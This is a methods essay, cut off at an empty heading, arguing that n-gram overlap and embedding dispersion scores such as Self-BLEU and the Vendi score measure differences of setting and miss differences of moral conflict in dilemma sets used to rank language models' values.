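# Why embedding dispersion and n-gram overlap misreport the variety of moral conflicts

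## When do two dilemmas pose the same moral conflict?

Researchers use "moral dilemma" to mean a short text about someone who must choose between two actions, each supported by a moral reason. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, give the duty not to kill and the duty to help as a typical pair of reasons. Psychologists use these texts to find out which reason people put first. Researchers now test language models the same way, but with thousands of dilemmas, often written by a language model.

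Asking a model what it values is a poor substitute for observing its choices. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked privacy fourteenth out of sixteen values when asked, but their choices in 3,000 dilemmas ranked it first. Each time a model picks an action, the values behind that action score a win and the values behind the other action score a loss. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that the ranking uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another, because a dilemma rarely tests one value in isolation. Chiu and colleagues then used the values to predict risky behaviour, including on a separate test of harmful requests.

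Other researchers draw broader conclusions from similar dilemmas. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave twenty models 1,730 dilemmas and report that the more consistent models preferred truth to loyalty 93.48% of the time. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, trained small models on dilemmas to put one value above another with more than 98% accuracy.

All of this depends on the dilemmas being different from one another, and the number of texts is weak evidence of that. A value ranking drawn from a hundred versions of one conflict is still based on only one conflict. Agarwal and Choudhury's set has 12,000 dilemmas but covers only three pairs of values in twenty everyday scenarios, with 200 dilemmas for each combination. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, expand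 36 templates into 1,440 questions.

Statisticians have a standard way to put a number on the loss. Suppose a test of n questions consists of groups of m related questions, and let ρ be the correlation between results within a group. The test then carries about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With ρ = 0 nothing is lost. With ρ = 1 each group counts as a single observation, the limiting case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems written from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. With 100 problems from ten templates it was 9.2. Qiu's estimate of ρ was 0.74, and at that value a hundred problems from a single template are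 worth about 1.3 independent ones.

ρ may well be lower for retellings of a moral conflict than for maths problems, since a model's choice can change with incidental details. But narrow coverage is a bigger problem than imprecision. If all hundred dilemmas concern medical secrecy, the ranking covers only medical secrecy, however narrow its error bars are.

People who build these sets know that the texts may differ only in wording. In *Me, Myself, and π*, for example, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid a set that "collapses to a single 'template' with superficial rewordings". To support a claim of variety, researchers often compute a score from either the wording the texts share or their spread in an embedding space, where a trained model places texts it treats as similar close together. To judge whether such a score is any good, we first need to know when two texts pose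 the same dilemma.

### Four short texts

- **A.** "A doctor learns that her patient, who has asked for secrecy, has an infection he could pass to his wife. Should she tell the wife?"
- **B.** "Bound by confidence, an accountant finds that a client's rented flats have a boiler that may explode. Does he warn the tenants?"
- **C.** "A doctor learns that her patient, who has asked for secrecy, has an infection he could not pass to his wife. Should she tell the wife?"
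- **D.** "A doctor has one ventilator and must choose between the patient who came first and the one likelier to survive."

The only words A and B share are *a*, *an*, *that*, *he* and *the*. The two dilemmas differ in *setting*, the surface circumstances of a dilemma, such as place, profession, names and objects. They have the same *value pair*, the two values that are opposed in a dilemma, here confidentiality and preventing harm. In both, a professional owes somebody secrecy, an outsider seems to suspect nothing, and there is a danger that is real but not certain. These facts belong to the *conflict*, which consists of the opposed considerations the agent must choose between and the facts that give each its weight. A and B therefore pose the same conflict in different settings.

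C repeats every word of A in the same order and adds only the word *not*. This removes the danger to the wife, which was the doctor's reason to break confidentiality. Perhaps the wife would still like to know that her husband is ill, but that is a different and much weaker consideration. The possibility of infection is a *decisive detail*, a fact whose change alters what ought to be done or which considerations are in conflict. Here the change alters both, but a change can also alter only one. If the infection in A is a common cold, confidentiality still conflicts with preventing harm, but hardly anyone would want the doctor to speak.

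A and D both involve a doctor and patients, but they pose different moral conflicts. The doctor in D has to weigh the fairness of taking patients in turn against the better chance of saving a life, and nobody has a secret to keep. Yet a plain count of shared words puts D closer to A than B is, because D shares seven words with A, including *doctor* and *patient*, and B shares five.

The value pair describes a conflict only coarsely, and the details it omits can decide which action is right. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that a duty such as keeping a promise binds us unless a weightier one, such as averting a serious accident, overrides it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry, Ross saw no general rule for telling which duty is weightier. If Ross was right, two dilemmas can oppose the same duties and call for opposite actions.

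A dilemma can also fit a category without posing the conflict that the category is meant to capture. In *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, Kahane and Shackel (2010) examined a set of dilemmas that many brain-imaging studies had used to contrast good consequences with moral duty. Five philosophers sorted the dilemmas by the considerations that could support each choice. Only 45% of the "impersonal" dilemmas and 48% of the "personal" ones set consequences against duty. In one of the others, a young architect could push a hateful boss off a building and pass it off as an accident. The case meets the formal criteria for a personal moral dilemma, but the only reason to push is that the architect's life would be more pleasant.

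### The choice of grain

Whether A and B pose the same moral conflict depends on how much detail the description of a conflict should include.

| What the description includes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value pair | confidentiality, preventing harm | confidentiality, preventing harm |
| Agent's role | professional who owes secrecy | professional who owes secrecy |
| Probability of harm | possible, not certain | possible, not certain |
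| Consent to disclosure | patient has asked for secrecy | client's wishes unstated |
| Who is at risk | patient's wife | client's tenants |
| Numbers at risk | one | several |

The two texts match if we compare only the value pair, the role and the probability, but they differ if we also compare consent or the number of people at risk. The accountant arguably has the stronger case for speaking, because an explosion could kill a houseful of people.

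The choice changes the size of a dataset as much as the comparison of two texts. Naphade and colleagues generated their dilemmas from four lists: six moral conflicts (truth against harm, for instance), five kinds of relationship between the agent and the people affected, five domains such as medicine or law, and five complications such as an irreversible choice. One dilemma for every combination makes 750, of which they kept the 196 that most divided a panel of three judge models. How many conflicts do the 750 contain? Six, if only the value pair counts. Thirty, if the relationship counts too, and 150 with the complication. To reach 750 one has to count the domain, which is mostly setting. (Only mostly: Naphade and colleagues remark that the domain changes which norms apply, and a doctor's duty of secrecy is not quite an accountant's.)

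Dilemmas that pose the same conflict under a coarse classification can pose different conflicts under a finer one. In all 46 dilemmas that Christensen and colleagues prepared, the agent must decide whether to kill someone so that more people live, so the whole set is a single conflict if we classify by value pair alone. In one, a helicopter is losing height and the agent can save the others aboard by throwing out a patient, who will die in the crash anyway if nobody acts. In others, the victim is in no danger until the agent steps in. People accept the killing more readily when the victim would have died anyway. Christensen and colleagues also varied whether the agent does the harm directly, whether the agent gains by it, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. These four facts, with two possibilities each, allow up to sixteen conflicts within the one value pair, and participants'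 judgements varied with all four.

Smaller facts can also matter. In an older version of another dilemma, the person to be sacrificed was the foreman of a nuclear plant that the agent suspected of breaking safety rules. Christensen and colleagues removed the suspicion because it made the foreman look responsible for the accident and so easier to sacrifice.

Language models also respond to facts that the value pair leaves out. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), changes to the context of a scenario made nearly all models more willing to break a rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that the closeness of a relationship and the severity of the case have opposite effects on the weight of loyalty. When Yuan and colleagues added bad consequences to the action a model had chosen and good ones to the alternative,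 GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6% of dilemmas and the much smaller Qwen2-7B in 31.9%. Even the ranking of sixteen values by Chiu and colleagues depends on who is affected, and a single list averages over those differences. Justice stood on average 6.9 places higher when the value concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, while truthfulness stood 3.8 places lower.

A detail of a dilemma is decisive if it changes what ought to be done, and an experiment can't establish that just by showing that the detail changes the answer. Before any training, the small Llama models that Agarwal and Choudhury tested mostly picked whichever option came first, and nobody thinks that the order of options is a moral consideration. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) gave 334 students three dilemmas with different settings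 and the same trade-off, killing one stranger to save five. Some students read the full story and some only the closing questions. The story made no difference to whether they judged the killing acceptable, but it made them readier to say they would do it, partly because the act then seemed more plausible. The setting can therefore change a response without changing the moral conflict.

That leaves moral judgement as the basis for deciding how finely to distinguish conflicts, but it does not determine a single level of detail. Lawyers have long known that cases are always "potentially distinguishable", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Any two cases differ in something that might matter. If every such difference counted, each text would pose its own conflict, and counting conflicts would be the same as counting texts. A fixed list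 of relevant facts would help, but it is doubtful that one exists. The encyclopedia's entry *Moral Particularism* describes the particularist view that a feature can count for an action in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. For example, the number of people at risk may decide who gets a ventilator but have no bearing on whether a doctor may gossip about a patient. Opponents of particularism believe that general principles determine what matters, but they would still have to agree on the principles.

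The right level of detail for describing a conflict depends on the use. Value pairs and a few further facts are enough for a broad ranking of values, but testing whether a model notices that the patient in C cannot infect his wife requires a much finer description. A count of conflicts therefore means little unless its author states the level of detail used.

Even with this freedom, a score should track differences in the moral conflict. A and C differ even at the coarsest grain because they involve different pairs of values. A and B differ at a fine grain because of the number of people in danger and the client's unstated wishes. If a score separates A and B because one mentions a boiler and the other an infection, it matches the fine-grained distinction only by accident.

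One possible error is therefore to count different settings as different conflicts. If A is retold with a priest, a lawyer and a bank clerk, a score based on wording or topic will make the set look varied. Zhang and colleagues came close to this error when they took low word similarity among questions from the same template as evidence of diversity, though part of their aim was to stop models from relying on memorised keywords, and varied wording helps with that. The other error is to miss a change of conflict between similar texts. A and C look like duplicates, so a researcher who deletes near-duplicates from a dataset would probably remove one of them.

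## What do n-gram overlap and embedding dispersion measure?

N-gram overlap counts the words that texts share, and embedding dispersion measures how far apart the texts are in embedding space. Neither takes a description of the conflict as input, so changing the conflict can affect the score only by changing the wording or the text's position in that space.

### Shared words

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. *N-gram overlap* is the share of such sequences that texts have in common, and researchers read low overlap as high diversity. For two texts the simplest version is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of n-grams found in both texts by the number found in at least one:

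$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

In the previous section's examples, text A, about the doctor whose patient could infect his wife, contains 23 different words. Text B, about the accountant and the boiler, contains 20, five of which also occur in A. Together they use 23 + 20 − 5 = 38 different words, so their index is 5/38, or 0.13. Text C consists of A's 23 words plus *not*, so its index with A is 23/24, or 0.96. Text D, about the ventilator, shares 7 of 33 different words with A, giving an index of 0.21, which is also higher than B's.

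Deleting common words such as *a* and *the* beforehand doesn't help. It removes every word that A and B share, so their overlap falls to zero. Many standard lists of words to delete also include *not*, and without that word the vocabularies of A and C are identical.

Other scores rate a whole set of texts at once. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced *distinct-n* while trying to cure chatbots of dull answers. (On film dialogue, four stock replies such as "I don't know" made up 32% of a standard model's output.) They divided the number of different n-grams by the total number of words. Later researchers mostly divide by the total number of n-grams:

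$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the set}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams in the set}}$$

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced *Self-BLEU* in *Texygen*, a platform for testing text generators. Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, which scores a machine translation by the share of its n-grams that also occur in a reference translation. BLEU usually takes the geometric mean of these shares for n from one to four and lowers the result if the translation is too short. Self-BLEU treats each text in turn as the translation and the rest of the set as references, then averages the scores. A high value means the set is repetitive.

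| Score | A and B (one conflict, two settings) | A and C (two conflicts, one setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, single words | 5/38 = 0.13 | 23/24 = 0.96 |
| Jaccard, word pairs | 0/45 = 0 | 23/26 = 0.88 |
| Distinct-1 | 38/47 = 0.81 | 24/51 = 0.47 |
| Distinct-2 | 45/45 = 1 | 26/49 = 0.53 |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 0.90 |

A and B are the more diverse pair on all five scores. They reach the maximum diversity on three of them because they share no two consecutive words.

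Length also distorts some of these scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2024) added up distinct-1 to distinct-4 for 500 news articles. The full articles scored 2.64 out of a possible 4, but the same articles cut to their first three sentences scored 3.04. Longer texts repeat more of their vocabulary, so the ratio drops even if the subject matter is just as varied. Two sets of dilemmas with different average lengths are therefore not comparable on distinct-n, and the paper advises reporting length alongside any such score. It also tested the *compression ratio*, the size of a file divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which is large when strings recur. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the other n-gram scores and is much faster to compute, but it also measures repeated strings.

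All of these scores can detect a generator that keeps producing the same sentences, which is what they were designed to do. Variety is harder to measure in dilemmas because most of their nouns (*doctor*, *patient*, *infection*, *wife*) belong to the setting. Changing the setting replaces nearly all of these nouns, but changing the conflict may take only one extra word.

### How an encoder learns where to put a text

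Embeddings are meant to capture what a text means, however it is worded. A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, its *sentence embedding*. The popular small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers per text. Researchers usually compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

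An encoder learns from pairs of texts that belong together. In each training step it embeds a batch of pairs, and for every text the training scores how well the true partner stands out from the partners of all the other texts. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the two texts in pair i, and τ is a constant, the usual penalty is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

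Lowering the penalty moves partners closer together and everything else in the batch farther apart. The similarity between two texts' embeddings therefore depends on which texts are partners and which others happen to be in the batch.

According to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* documentation, the encoder's training data contain more than a billion pairs. About 726 million come from Reddit comments, 116 million link the abstracts of scientific papers that cite one another, 77 million are duplicate questions, and 64 million join a question to its answer. (These counts are not exact shares of the training, which sampled the datasets with different weights.)

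Partners of these kinds nearly always share a topic. Suppose one pair is a question about medical confidentiality and its answer, and the other answers in the batch are about tax returns, sourdough and graphics cards. An encoder can find the right answer by topic alone, whether or not its vectors encode that the patient is infectious. A Reddit reply may also contradict the comment above it, and a paper may cite another to refute it, but training still moves their vectors closer together.

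Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page also lists SNLI and MultiNLI, collections of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Training on these pairs can help an encoder distinguish a sentence from its negation. But they are a small part of the listed data, which is mainly question–answer, search and paraphrase data, so I expect topic to dominate the distances between embeddings, though I can't tell from the training data alone by how much.

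Text length is also a problem. Most encoders accept only a limited amount of text and cut off the rest (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026, *emb-diversity*). If a long dilemma mentions only in its last sentence that the patient is no longer infectious, the embedding may not reflect that fact.

### Two ways to measure spread

*Embedding dispersion* covers any score of how widely a set of texts is spread in embedding space. The most common is *mean pairwise distance*. For n texts with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ it is

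$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

The same method works with any measure of similarity. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) averaged similarity scores over all pairs and reversed the sign to get a diversity score.

An average over pairs is easy to understand, but once a set has a moderate number of distinct groups, adding more barely raises it. Suppose the texts fall into k equal groups, identical within a group and completely dissimilar between groups. In a large set, the mean distance is then about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.90 for ten groups and 0.99 for a hundred.

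Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that keeps growing. They borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers often describe the diversity of a habitat by the exponential of the entropy of its species. A habitat with k equally common species scores k, and one in which a single species dominates scores close to 1. Texts do not come sorted into species, so the *Vendi score* starts from a matrix K that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for the similarity of a text to itself. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, and a matrix of cosines always satisfies this. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of K/n then add up to 1 and can play the part of species frequencies:

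$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If no two texts have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Researchers therefore read the score as an effective number of distinct items. Engineers know the same quantity as the *effective rank* of K, the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values after scaling them to add up to 1. (The effective rank of the table of embeddings itself is a different number, because the singular values of that table are the square roots of K's eigenvalues.)

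The two scores can produce very different rankings. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, and one ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score. Its molecules differed a good deal on average, but they included clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

The similarities in K determine what the Vendi score counts. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with objects that have a shape and a colour. For a red circle, a red square, a red star and a red cross, the score is 1, the number of colours, if objects count as similar when they have the same colour. It is 4, the number of shapes, if they count as similar when they have the same shape. Dilemmas likewise have a setting and a conflict, so a researcher who wants to count conflicts needs similarities that depend on the conflict. Cosines between sentence embeddings depend on both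 setting and conflict, in unknown proportions.

### Setting and conflict in one distance

A simple model shows what happens when both contribute. Suppose that the embedding of a dilemma is the sum of a constant μ, a part that depends on its setting, a part that depends on its conflict, and a residual for everything else, such as phrasing:

$$x=\mu+s+c+r$$

Let s, c and r be independent of one another with mean zero, and write $\sigma^2_{\text{setting}}$ for the average squared length of s, and likewise for c and r. Now draw two dilemmas x and x′ independently. The constant cancels, and the difference between their settings contributes

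$$E\lVert s-s'\rVert^2=E\lVert s\rVert^2+E\lVert s'\rVert^2-2E\langle s,s'\rangle=2\sigma^2_{\text{setting}}$$

because the last term is zero for independent draws. The same holds for c and r, and the cross terms between different parts also vanish. The mean squared distance between two dilemmas is therefore

$$E\lVert x-x'\rVert^2=2\bigl(\sigma^2_{\text{setting}}+\sigma^2_{\text{conflict}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}\bigr)$$

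$\sigma^2_{\text{conflict}}$ is zero in a set that retells one conflict in many settings, and $\sigma^2_{\text{setting}}$ is zero in a set that poses many conflicts in one setting. If the residuals are equally large, the one-conflict set scores higher whenever its $\sigma^2_{\text{setting}}$ exceeds the other set's $\sigma^2_{\text{conflict}}$.

Encoders commonly give all vectors length 1, which makes the squared distance between two vectors twice their cosine distance. Mean cosine distance is then the sum of the three variances. Suppose these are 0.65 for setting, 0.05 for conflict and 0.05 for the residual. A set with one conflict in many settings has no conflict variance, so it scores 0.70. A set with equally varied settings and a different conflict in every dilemma scores only 0.75. If the second set's settings were slightly more uniform, with a variance of 0.55, it would score 0.65 and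 rank below the set with a single conflict.

Under the model, a change of conflict moves the vector by the same amount and in the same direction in every setting. This is surely not exactly true, since a duty of secrecy means something different for a doctor than for a neighbour, and the words that express it differ too. Adding an interaction term for such effects wouldn't fix the score, because it would raise the score of a one-conflict set along with the others. The formula is also only an approximation for vectors of length 1, because they can't be sums of fully independent parts.

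The assumption that setting and conflict are independent fails in ordinary life, where choices about who gets a ventilator arise in hospitals and conflicts of loyalty arise among friends. If the two parts of the vector are correlated, the mean squared distance gains a term $4E\langle s,c\rangle$, and a set with many settings will usually contain many conflicts too. Embedding dispersion could then work as a rough proxy for the variety of conflicts. But researchers who generate dilemmas often break this link on purpose. Agarwal and Choudhury combined every value pair with every everyday scenario, and Naphade and colleagues began with one dilemma for every combination on their lists. Setting and conflict are almost independent by design in such sets, so a wide spread of settings is no evidence of a wide spread of conflicts.

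The Vendi score has the same problem because it is computed from K. If every pair of n texts has similarity s, K/n has one eigenvalue of (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and n − 1 eigenvalues of (1 − s)/n. If four retellings of one conflict in very different settings all have similarity 0.3 to one another, the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.175, and the score is 3.56. If four conflicts in one setting all have similarity 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, and the score is 1.42.

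| Set | Similarity of each pair | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conflict in 4 settings | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.56 | 1 |
| 4 conflicts in one setting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 4 |
| One conflict in 100 settings | 0.3 | 0.7 | 44.8 | 1 |
| 100 conflicts in one setting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.18 | 100 |

The error gets worse with more texts. A hundred retellings of a single conflict score as 45 distinct items, and a hundred different conflicts in one hospital ward score as two. These similarities are invented, and finding out how close real encoders come to them requires measurements on texts that change only the setting. The error comes from the similarities rather than the formula. If K contained a 1 for every pair with the same conflict and a 0 for every other pair, the Vendi scores would be exactly 1, 4, 1 and 100.

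### What a benchmark of topics can establish

Until recently, hardly anyone had tested dispersion scores systematically. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) collects 21 of them and introduces a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test which ones respond to diversity and to which aspect of it. The paper divides diversity into three components, following Andy Stirling (2007). *Variety* is the number of categories in a set, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread over them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from one another.

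Variety, balance and disparity all matter for dilemmas. Suppose a set has six conflicts, with one taking up 90% of the texts and the other five 2% each. It has more variety than a set with two conflicts, but very poor balance. Its Vendi score, computed from the conflict labels, would be about 1.6. Disparity is lower if the six conflicts are all versions of secrecy against safety than if they also include fairness and loyalty.

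For each component, Su, Wegmann and colleagues made series of five datasets with 10,000 items each, in which only that component increased, and checked whether each score put the five in the right order. They did this with simulated vectors and with sentences from Wikipedia. Six scores did well on all three components of the simulated data, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9 and little variation between runs. None reached that standard on real sentences. Mean pairwise distance did respectably in the simulation, but on Wikipedia its average correlation was only about half as high, and the researchers advise against using it. These scores did better on the Wikipedia sentences:

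| Score | What it computes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | for each text, the entropy of its distances to all others, scaled to add up to 1; then the sum over texts | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | sum of squared distances from each text to the centre of its cluster | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | effective number of distinct items | 0.77 |

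No score responded to one component alone, so a rise in any of them could mean that a set has more categories, a more even spread or categories that lie further apart. The scores also depended on the encoder. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety and balance poorly with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but reasonably well with the larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. As Su, Wegmann and colleagues expected, the scores did not detect semantic diversity at all with an encoder trained to represent writing style. The researchers conclude that an encoder must capture the kind of diversity one wants to measure.

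That conclusion applies to Su, Wegmann and colleagues' own benchmark if the aim is to count conflicts. The categories in the Wikipedia data are topics such as anthropology, materials science and national legislatures. A sentence counts as belonging to a topic if it comes from an article filed under that topic, but a manual check of 750 sentences found that about 18% had no visible connection to their topic. The researchers also chose the topics by embedding their names and picking ones that lay far apart. A score that orders these datasets correctly is sensitive to topic, and a dilemma's topic is mostly its setting. Graph Entropy may measure spread better than mean pairwise distance does, and so may also be better at detecting a change of setting, such as from a hospital to a bank.

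The simulated data don't resemble the dilemma problem either. At 384 dimensions, the category centres vary about 39 times as much along each dimension as the items within a category do. In the additive model's terms, the part that matters is far larger than the residual, and no second factor like setting cuts across the categories. The open question for dilemmas is whether a score can detect a small conflict term when the setting term is large, and EmbDivBench does not test that.

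Su, Velayuthan and colleagues found similar results with the emb-diversity software. They started with 1,000 lines of news, then replaced some with scientific abstracts, and then with material from GitHub and YouTube as well, keeping the total at 1,000. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 203, and the mean pairwise distance from 0.81 to 0.95. They also compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The human and model essays had almost identical mean pairwise distances with a general-purpose semantic encoder (0.825 and 0.824), but not with a style encoder (0.348 and 0.089). Essays on the same topics can argue for very different things, and a dispersion score from a semantic encoder gives little indication of whether they do.

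### The case for embeddings

Researchers adopted embedding scores because they beat n-gram scores at telling new content from new phrasing. In 2020 Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write five different responses to a prompt, then pick one and rephrase it five times. A good score should rate the first set as more diverse. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one of the rephrased sets included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", which share no words but say much the same thing. On three kinds of prompt, the n-gram score distinct-n correlated with the true difference in content at 0.57, 0.34 and 0.33. An embedding score from Sentence-BERT, an early sentence encoder, reached 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68. Human ratings did better than both, at 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78.

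Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, repeated the comparison with newer models and twelve scores. Language models wrote sets of four sentences that all had to use the same few words, such as *walk*, *dog*, *take*, *park* and *couple*. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and the researchers checked whether each score ranked the same set in a pair as more diverse. People who judged 70 of the pairs agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time. On sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o's ratings in 48.4% of cases, no better than chance. An embedding-based version of the Vendi score agreed in 80.7%.

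Much of that gap comes from the half of the experiment that used poor-quality sets, such as sentences with their words in random order, which n-gram scores rate as highly diverse. On those sets, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o only 27.6% of the time. On sensible sentences by GPT-4-turbo, it agreed 73.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the Vendi score and 72.3% for average cosine similarity, the counterpart of mean pairwise distance. On sensible sentences by two smaller models, average cosine similarity beat self-BLEU by three and eight percentage points. Dilemma sets consist of readable texts, so these smaller differences are the relevant ones.

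Embeddings are still the better tool for finding dilemmas that repeat both the setting and the conflict in new words. If a model rewrites text A as "A physician discovers that a man in her care, who wants his diagnosis kept private, is contagious to his spouse", the two versions will have little n-gram overlap and will count as different texts. An encoder trained on paraphrases will probably place them close together.

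Neither experiment tested whether they can also recognise a conflict in a new setting. Both experiments used many prompts, but each set of crowdworkers' responses answered a single prompt, and Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compared only sets that language models had written for the same input. A shared prompt usually keeps the topic much the same, so the setting term in the additive model is small, and much of the remaining distance reflects what the texts say about the topic. In a set of dilemmas about doctors, accountants and bank clerks, the topic varies from one text to the next.

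## What happens to the scores when one conflict is moved into many settings?

Teachers of professional ethics sometimes need several versions of one dilemma, set in medicine, law or engineering. In *Contextual Diversity Measure (CDM) for Controllable Story Generation in Large Language Models*, Susilo, Suominen and Haslum (2026) designed a score for how much such versions differ in setting while their underlying structure stays fixed. To test it, they moved sentences into near and distant domains. They also ran the standard diversity scores on the same sentences, so their results show how those scores change when the setting does.

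The fixed structure consists of *semantic roles*, which record who does what, to what and where. In one example, someone conducts an activity in a place whose status has recently changed. That person can be Armin, who does fieldwork in a country that is now a conflict zone, or Jessica, who does market research in a region that is now an economic hotspot.

The dataset has 218 structures with three texts each: a reference text from academic life, a version in a distant domain such as business or journalism, and a version in a near domain, such as a different academic situation. Eight structures come from cases that the US National Institutes of Health developed for research-ethics training, and an expert marked their roles by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 210 sets, using the eight as examples.

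### How the Contextual Diversity Measure works

CDM compares only the fillers, the words or phrases that occupy the roles. It first turns each filler into a vector by averaging the embeddings of its words and scaling the result to length 1. Let $\hat e_{i,j}$ be the vector for role j in text i. The mean of a text's filler vectors is its centroid $C_i$, and the *centroid direction* η points from one text's centroid to the other's:

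$$\eta=\frac{C_2-C_1}{\lVert C_2-C_1\rVert}$$

This direction stands for the overall shift between the two texts, for example from academia to business. The change at a single role is $\Delta_j=\hat e_{2,j}-\hat e_{1,j}$. CDM splits it into a part along η, whose length is $\tau_j$, and a part at right angles to η, whose length is $\nu_j$. The directional part follows the general change of domain, and the orthogonal part is whatever else changed at that role. A weighted sum combines the two lengths, and an S-shaped function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

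$$g_j=\zeta\bigl(\lambda\tau_j+(1-\lambda)\nu_j\bigr),\qquad G_j=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\tanh\bigl(\gamma\sqrt2\,(g_j-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The final score is the average of $G_j$ over all roles and all pairs of texts. Susilo and colleagues set λ to ½, which weights both parts equally. They chose ζ and γ separately for each kind of embedding by trying many values.

The two parts are at right angles, so $\tau_j^2+\nu_j^2=\lVert\Delta_j\rVert^2$, and the sum $\tau_j+\nu_j$ is at least the distance between the two fillers and at most 41% larger. The split therefore has a limited effect, and CDM is roughly an average, over the roles, of how unlike the fillers are. With the values chosen for the MiniLM encoder, a filler that stays the same contributes 0.08, and one whose replacement is at right angles to it contributes between 0.50 and 0.73. No term in the formula depends on whether the agent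 still faces the same choice with the new fillers.

### Near and distant domains

For each structure, Susilo and colleagues paired the reference text with its distant version and with its near version. They then counted how often each score rated the distant pair as more diverse.

| Score | Sets written by language models | Research-ethics sets |
|---|---|---|
| CDM (FastText word vectors) | 91.9% | 8 of 8 |
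| Sentence similarity | 91.0% | 7 of 8 |
| Self-BLEU | 86.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Distinct-2 | 85.8% | 6 of 8 |
| Distinct-1 | 82.9% | 6 of 8 |
| BERTScore | 74.9% | 8 of 8 |

Sentence similarity here is the cosine between two sentence embeddings. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using vectors that depend on context. Both scores are reversed so that a high value means diverse.

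CDM's lead over sentence similarity amounts to about two cases in 210. Susilo and colleagues put more weight on the size of the gap between distant and near pairs, which totaled 161 for the best version of CDM and 29 for sentence similarity. They argue that large gaps give a clearer signal for training a text generator. But ζ and the S-shaped function stretch CDM's scale, and stretching any score's scale enlarges its gaps. The percentages, on which sentence similarity does almost as well, are the fairer comparison.

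Susilo and colleagues want scores that respond strongly to setting, but the same scores mislead anyone who reads them as a measure of variety of conflict. If all three versions of a text pose the same conflict, the distant pair and the near pair each contain one conflict, and a count of conflicts would rate them equal. The standard scores rated the distant pair as more varied in 75% to 91% of the sets that language models wrote. This fits the variance derivation in the previous section, where a wide range of settings alone produces a high score. The experiment can't show how the effect of setting compares with the effect of conflict, because no version kept the setting and changed the conflict.

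The texts are also simpler than real dilemmas. Claude and GPT were told to write sentences with a realistic scenario, which need not involve a hard choice. Reviewers checked that the sentence structure and roles matched across versions, but the labels "distant" and "near" reflect what the models were told to write. Some of the apparent errors in sentence similarity may have occurred because the "distant" version was not very distant.

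### When the conflict does not survive the move

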